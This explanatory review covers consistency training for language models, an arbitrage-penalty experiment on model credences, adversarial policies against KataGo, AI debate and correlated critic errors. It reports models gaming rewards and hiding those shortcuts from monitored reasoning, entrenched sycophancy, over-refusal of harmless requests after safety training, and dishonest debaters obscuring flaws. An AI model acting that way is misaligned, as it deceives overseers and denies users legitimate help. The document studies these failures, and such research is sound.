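The consistency score is 0 when a group of answers fits together and −1 when it doesn't, and λ sets how much consistency matters. One objection is that developers would still have to specify which answers should agree. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is much easier than producing answers that do, so a language model could do the checking. They also warn that a model might score well on consistency by becoming too cautious to say anything useful, so they keep the usual score in the objective.

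### Making a model's descriptions match its behavior

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models' descriptions of themselves. They first trained a model to imitate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of heads between 10% and 90%. For half of the coins, the model saw both sample flips and the chance of heads. For the other half, it saw only flips, and it learned to imitate these coins but could not state their chances of heads.

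The researchers then rewarded the model when the chance it stated for a coin fitted the flips it produced for that coin. They did this for 40 of the coins it couldn't describe and kept the other 10 for testing. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than always giving the average. On the 10 test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Another model, which had learned the true chances of the other 90 coins, scored 0.62. Rewarding consistency therefore worked about as well as training on the true chances.

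In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B described how it handled certain kinds of request, and a panel of AI judges scored whether its replies followed the description. Training the descriptions to fit the replies made the descriptions much more informative. When another model used them to write requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused 92% of those requests, up from 36%. Training the replies to fit the descriptions cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% to 10%.

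In early attempts, the model often settled on the rule "be safe" for every situation. Its behavior may have fitted this rule, but the rule was too vague to predict what the model would do. Pres and colleagues had to ask for more specific descriptions, penalize needless refusals and choose judges with conflicting ethical views, because they would interpret a vague rule differently. Another model, Qwen3-8B, produced too few refusals to test its rules against.

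### When agreement improves accuracy

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that coherence can make answers more accurate. It uses "coherent" in a different sense, to describe a set of answers that the model assigns a high probability as a whole. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Another 35% put mustard on burgers, but only half of them put ketchup on fries. Mustard is then a likelier answer than mayonnaise for burgers, but mayonnaise on both is a likelier combination than mustard and ketchup. A model that answers each question separately can miss the likelier combination, much like the model in Goldstein's example.

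Qiu and colleagues' method searches for likely combinations of answers by repeatedly picking a question and answering it again, given the current answers to other questions. They prove that favoring such combinations helps a model generalize from a few correct examples, and that their worst-case guarantee is best when the model's expectations are closest to the truth.

The researchers tried the method with Llama 3.2 1B on sets of 100 grade-school math problems. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, although the model never saw a correct answer to these problems. In earlier trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that supported one another but were wrong. They reduced this problem by drawing half the new answers from the model's original prompt. The method changed only the examples in the prompt, not the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show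 what training on coherence would do.

Training a model to agree with itself can also make a mistake more common. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer 60% of the time, and is trained to copy the majority answer from three attempts. The majority will be sycophantic about 65% of the time, so training makes sycophancy more common. If the model had started at 30%, the majority would be sycophantic only about 22% of the time, and training would make sycophancy rarer.

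In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that training a model to agree with itself can either reduce or increase misbehavior. They trained 108 versions of open models to misbehave, then applied seven methods that make a model agree with itself. With two of the methods, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) fell in about 80% of runs. But sycophancy fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and rose more often than it fell.

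Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training removes faults that disappear when the prompt or sampling method changes, and strengthens faults that don't. Selecting the most consistent answers caused only part of this effect, since much of the reduction in the less stable faults came from training the models on their own output without any selection.

### A test that fell below its threshold

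Dragonevskiy ran the most direct test of a penalty on arbitrage profit. He first measured four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using questions about real facts, such as capitals and mountain heights, and invented ones. Each question came in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian.

Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 in every model. The highest median was 0.024, which met this condition. Dragonevskiy accepted the result for the median but, on closer inspection, found contradictions that the median had hidden. A model that answered yes to everything would be perfectly coherent about rewordings of a claim and about "A and B", and would contradict itself only on negations. A median across these kinds of question can therefore be close to zero even if the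 model does very badly on one of them.

The models also had cross-context incoherence, which means they gave different credences for the same claim when only the wording, language or format of the question changed. The table compares the medians with the profit from trading between the Russian yes-or-no format and the English true-or-false format:

| Model | Median profit in the original test | Average profit between formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 between formats |
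|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 8% |

A profit above 0.25 means that the two credences were more than 50 percentage points apart, so changing the format shifted the smallest model's credence by that much for a quarter of the claims.

The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals, but its median profit was 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. Dragonevskiy's theorem about text prediction would lead us to expect contradictions between formats, but finding them after the original test failed is weaker evidence than predicting them in advance.

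Some of the coherence in these results may be overconfidence, since a model that is consistently certain of every answer allows no arbitrage profit. The 7-billion-parameter model assigned credences above 95% or below 5% to roughly 90% or more of its answers. SmolLM3, however, was much less certain about invented facts than about real ones, as it should have been.

### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5 1.5B in two ways. One set of runs learned only whether certain factual claims were true. The other set learned the same facts but also paid a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible trader, who could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats. For each claim, the trader's profits were:

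negation profit = |p(claim) + p(negation) − 1| / 2

format profit = |p(claim in Russian) − p(claim in English)| / 2

On new claims, the median negation profit fell from 0.237 in the original model to 0.003 with the trader. But two of the four runs had collapsed, and they did no better than chance on simple reasoning about chains of comparisons, such as who is taller than whom. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a credence of 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative. In the other, its credences were extreme and mutually consistent but had little to do with the truth.

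Predd and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because any coherent set of credences satisfies a penalty on profit, not only the nearest one.

A second experiment therefore added an accuracy term, a squared-error penalty on the claims the trader bet on whenever their truth was known. Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight of the trader's profit in the main runs. Eight of the ten runs avoided collapse, which was exactly the number required to pass, and one of the other two narrowly missed the standard. The table shows averages across runs for both experiments:

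| Training | Runs | Negation profit | Format profit | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and trader | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, trader and accuracy term | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

The second row is direct evidence that correcting a model's errors doesn't necessarily make it coherent. Training on facts greatly improved accuracy, but both kinds of profit stayed about the same or rose slightly. When the penalty also compared answers, the negation profit almost disappeared. In the second experiment, a combined measure of errors and contradictions fell from 1.03 to 0.003 within 600 training steps. These contradictions therefore weren't especially hard to remove, but ordinary training had put little pressure on them.

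The accuracy term may not be the only thing that prevented collapse. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy saved each run every 200 steps and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, which also helps avoid ending up with a bad model. However, four further runs used the trader's original weight with the accuracy term and averaged 95% on chains of reasoning.

### What the trader added

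To separate the effects of the two penalties, Dragonevskiy trained the model on facts with the accuracy term but without the trader. The format profit was 0.137, slightly higher than the 0.116 from training on facts alone. Adding the trader lowered it to 0.041, so the whole improvement between formats came from the trader.

For negations, the accuracy term alone lowered the profit from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the trader lowered it to 0.0015. The accuracy term helps because it trains the model to give a true claim a credence near 1 and its negation a credence near 0, so the two add up to about 1.

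Dragonevskiy's prediction that coherence wouldn't spread from pairs of claims to sets of three was only partly right. In the first experiment, contradictions involving "A and B" stayed about the same as in the original model. But in the second experiment, profits on chains of comparisons fell to 0.0015, from 0.0036 in the original model, while training on facts alone raised them to 0.020. Whether coherence spreads may depend on shared vocabulary, since the trader had bet on other claims that used the same comparisons.

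Correcting answers after the fact was less reliable than training. Dragonevskiy moved each small group of the original model's credences to the nearest coherent set. This raised the share of correct answers from 53% to 61% for claims and their negations, but lowered it from 50% to 47% for rewordings of the same claim. For example, suppose the model gives a true claim a credence of 0.52 in one wording and 0.30 in another. Moving both to 0.41 lowers the total squared error from 0.72 to 0.70, but the model now gets both answers wrong instead of one.

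The trader doesn't need a list of valid bets. In another experiment, the trader was a small neural network that chose among four sets of bets that could guarantee a profit and four decoys that couldn't. It saw only prices and surface features, such as whether a sentence contained a negation. By the end of training, it put 75% of its budget on the valid sets, up from about 50%, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained against the best possible trader.

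### Larger models and new wordings

The method was less stable on Qwen2.5 7B. Negation profit fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the standard, so the method failed the stability test. The reduction between formats, from 0.059 to 0.030, was also just short of the factor of two that Dragonevskiy had required.

Dragonevskiy had used the same penalty weights as for the smaller model. Halving the trader's weight prevented collapse in two new runs, and raising the accuracy term's weight prevented it in two others. Four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved, but they suggest that a developer may need to find new weights for each model.

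The results were similar on Phi-3.5 mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family. Five of six runs were stable, and the format profit fell from 0.125 to 0.061. Dragonevskiy also tested these models on negations that began with "it is false that" instead of the "it is not the case that" used in training. The median profit was 0.126 without the trader and 0.0052 with it, compared with less than 0.00001 with the trader on the training wording. The models had therefore learned something about negation in general, and also something specific to the training wording.

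All of these questions came from simple templates. Dragonevskiy read each credence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the first word of its answer. This method produced wrong results three times before Dragonevskiy noticed. Dragonevskiy also set the success criteria before each experiment but didn't register them externally, so the only evidence of that timing is in the project's own files.

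### Pressure on written reasoning

Corrective pressure can change what a model reveals more than what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google looked for reward hacking, or shortcuts to a high score, in an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

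During the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

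These figures imply that the 61% drop greatly overstates any improvement. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it would have taken 126 by the end. It mentioned 89 of the first 100 and would have mentioned 80 of the 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

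A penalty on incoherence could have a similar effect, because it applies to the probabilities a model states. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, models' bets often didn't match their stated probabilities, so training could make the stated probabilities coherent without changing the bets. Reward-seeking would make this more likely. Dragonevskiy tested the trained models' answers to questions but not their decisions. Researchers could test whether the bets also become coherent by training a model on stated probabilities and then looking for contradictions in its bets.

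### Whether the error has to be measurable

Dragonevskiy's penalty worked by measuring contradictions, but training can sometimes make a model more coherent without measuring them. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to reward forecasts that matched what happened. Their model also became more coherent on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although the training didn't target coherence. Dragonevskiy's training on facts did not improve coherence. The two experiments used different models, questions and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

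Incoherence is easier to measure than most faults because a developer can calculate the arbitrage profit without knowing any of the right answers, even for forecasts about 2035. But in half of the runs in Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the model kept a penalty on this profit low with credences that were useless or wrong, and fixing this required claims already known to be true or false.

For forecasts about 2035, a developer could apply the accuracy term only to other questions and hope that the forecasts become more accurate too. Dragonevskiy's training similarly penalized contradictions about invented facts without applying an accuracy term to them. The published results don't show separately how informative the trained models' answers about those facts were. A better test would use real questions with known answers, withhold the answers to half of them during training, and check whether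 the model's forecasts on that half were accurate as well as coherent.

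## Experiments with adversaries and critics

The trader in Dragonevskiy's experiments chose from a short list of possible bets. Most opponents have no such list and must first discover where a model goes wrong. The board game Go is a good place to test whether pressure from such opponents removes errors. Only one player can win, so a mistake can lose the game, and the rules determine the winner without human raters.

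### A superhuman program that misjudges rings

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through continuations of those moves. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

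Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones once it was winning. It used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies and learned only from its own side of the games.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

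A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. It was otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from records of its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

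In these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. That estimate was badly wrong but coherent, so the adversary couldn't win by exploiting the probabilities alone and had to exploit something about Go that they didn't reflect.

### Why self-play left the error in place

There was good reason to expect self-play to remove a weakness like this, because an idealized version converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and real self-play tends to find the easy exploits.

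But KataGo trained mostly against itself. Because it rated rings as safe, it was unlikely to attack them, so the side with the ring probably kept it in most training games, which matched KataGo's estimate. The training took the equivalent of more than 20,000 days on one V100 GPU, but very little of it can have helped correct this error. In the earlier toy calculation, e would be close to zero.

The design of the network was another possible cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods and might fail to detect large shapes. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. An adversary beat it with the ring trick in 78% of games. This makes self-play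 the more likely cause, although a much deeper transformer might still do better.

This case only partly resembles limited capital. KataGo had a large training budget, but its opponent in training had the same blind spot, so more training of the same kind might have changed little.

### Three defenses and the attacks on them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, so the mistake was fairly easy to correct once training included it. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the trick.

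Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo that had received more of this training. They also tested the transformer and a third defense, in which they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. New adversaries beat all three:

| Defense | Program's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
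|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (June 2022) | 21,681 | 2,223 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 33,482 | 1,865 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | 41,511 | 3,671 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the final adversary | 28,296 | 7,337 | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a new adversary | 28,296 | 1,401 | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 2,632 | 65,536 | 78% |

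The adversaries' compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary they started from. This matters most for the transformer, where adapting the original adversary took only about 400 GPU-days. The adversary that beat the December 2023 version got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing and then exploited a rule against repeating positions, rather than using a ring.

The defenses made attacks harder. The new adversary that beat the nine-round program 81% of the time at 512 visits won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take an impractical amount of compute. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so these results may not hold for current Go programs.

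The search budget constrained efforts to remove the weakness, since finding attacks in the nine-round defense took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Short horizons and misleading feedback can't explain why the weakness survived, because every game ends with a score that correctly determines the winner.

But the best explanation may be that each correction generalized so little. To a human, the ring attacks are all much the same, and the same reply defeats them, which is to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. KataGo learned to resist each version and then lost to the next. If training against one version had taught it the general defense, the compute needed to find more attacks would have mattered much less. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute, and training against a more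 varied population of opponents.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A critic can show a judge where a model went wrong without having to beat the model at a game. In a proposed training method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human decides who wins. If the question is too large to judge directly, one debater breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach one the judge can check.

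*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters can explore only a small part of the argument. A calculation that is short for an AI can become impossibly long when written out in steps that a person can check. Debate therefore depends on the opponent knowing which claim to dispute.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

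*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers as an example. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different large primes. The debater splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false.

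The opponent can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To identify the false claim, the opponent would have to find a factor, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number of this size. An opponent who picks a range at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and the odds get worse each time the debaters divide the range again. The judge could run the fast test in this case, but many questions have no such shortcut.

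The judge can't just believe an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

This resembles a limited search budget, but it can be much more severe than the limit on capital that arbitrageurs face. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, enough money would always close the gap between price and value, but finding the flaw in an argument could take more computing power than anyone will ever have.

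### Doubting an argument without locating its flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the opponent can win without finding the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into claims as before. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

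In the example, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims a 99.9% chance of being true. If we treat the claims as independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without disputing any particular claim. If the prover can't tell which claim is false either, it can't show which estimate is badly wrong.

The protocol relies on the cryptographic idea of computational indistinguishability, which means that no efficient program can tell two things apart. The estimator's probabilities can be wrong, as long as the prover can't find a way to exploit the errors. Garrabrant and colleagues require much the same of a logical inductor's prices.

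Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate with roughly as much computing power as its opponent. The main assumption is stability, which roughly means that a correct answer has a supporting argument whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. An argument based on fifty independent measurements might qualify, since no single measurement matters much.

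The argument about prime numbers doesn't qualify. If the number is prime, all thousand claims are true, but lowering each claim's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion's probability to 37%. An honest prover with a correct but fragile argument could therefore fail to convince the judge. The protocol handles false conclusions better than true ones that depend on every step of a long argument.

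The guarantee also assumes that the judge is right about the smallest claims and that the debaters play well. Experiments would have to show whether training produces debaters who do.

### How well critics judge research

Current critics can struggle even with material that takes only a few minutes to read. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. A model wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

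The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. Someone who flipped a coin for each pair would match Fable 5's score about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten such people would match it about a third of the time. The result is therefore fairly weak evidence that even the best model could judge these proposals at all.

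Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison with humans is less certain than it looks. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to one another before settling their scores, while the models had worked alone. A co-author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Before these discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

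The researchers' preferences may also be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and the researchers who set the labels and those who checked them were equally reliable and made independent mistakes. To agree 77% of the time, each group would have to be right about 87% of the time. A model that matched the labels on 60% of pairs would then be right on about 64%.

A critic that is right 60% of the time resembles the noisy grader discussed earlier, which needed 25 times as many comparisons as a perfect one. A critic that is right 77% of the time would need only about 3.4 times as many. But more comparisons help only if the mistakes are random, and a model may make the same mistake every time it sees similar proposals.

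Short horizons may explain more than noise does, because nobody can tell how good a proposal was until somebody has done the research. By contrast, *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgment in research where experiments give feedback, and there the best model beat the expert baseline. *TASTE* and *TasteVal* also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that feedback made the difference. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors predicted that models' judgment would improve first in research where success is easy to measure, but was unsure how far the improvement would spread.

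### Critics that make the same mistakes

Using several critics to make up for their unreliability works well only if they make different mistakes. KataGo's self-play is an extreme example of shared mistakes, since its opponent had all the same beliefs about the game.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. The paper acknowledges that accurate models may agree for good reasons, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. A developer who picks the most accurate models as critics may still get critics that miss the same errors.

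*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked at forecasts from GPT-4o, a fairly old model, and from versions of Claude and Gemini. On 568 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might already have seen made almost no difference to the models' correlation.

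Correlation limits how much a developer can gain by averaging. If k forecasters have equally large errors, with an average of zero and a correlation of r between each pair, the expected squared error of their average is this fraction of one forecaster's:

1/k + (1 − 1/k) × r

With a correlation of 0.77, adding more forecasters soon achieves very little:

| Number of forecasters | Error left if r = 0 | Error left if r = 0.2 | Error left if r = 0.77 |
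|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 79% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 77% |

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how many blind spots the models share. Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. If the chance of rain is 60%, everyone who forecasts 60% will be off by the same amount, whether or not it rains. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human range comes from earlier research rather than the same questions.

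Critics who share a mistake resemble noise traders who all become too pessimistic at once. Synchronization risk is a worse comparison, because it involves traders who know the price is wrong and are unsure only about when the others will act. Critics with the same blind spot could all act on the same day and still leave the error in place.

A less accurate critic can be the more useful one to add. Suppose a developer averages an existing critic's estimates with those of a second critic. If the second is a near copy, with equally large errors that have a 0.95 correlation with the first critic's, averaging reduces the squared error by only 2.5%. If the second comes from a different source and has a 20% larger squared error, but its errors have only a 0.5 correlation with the first critic's, averaging reduces the squared error by about 18%.
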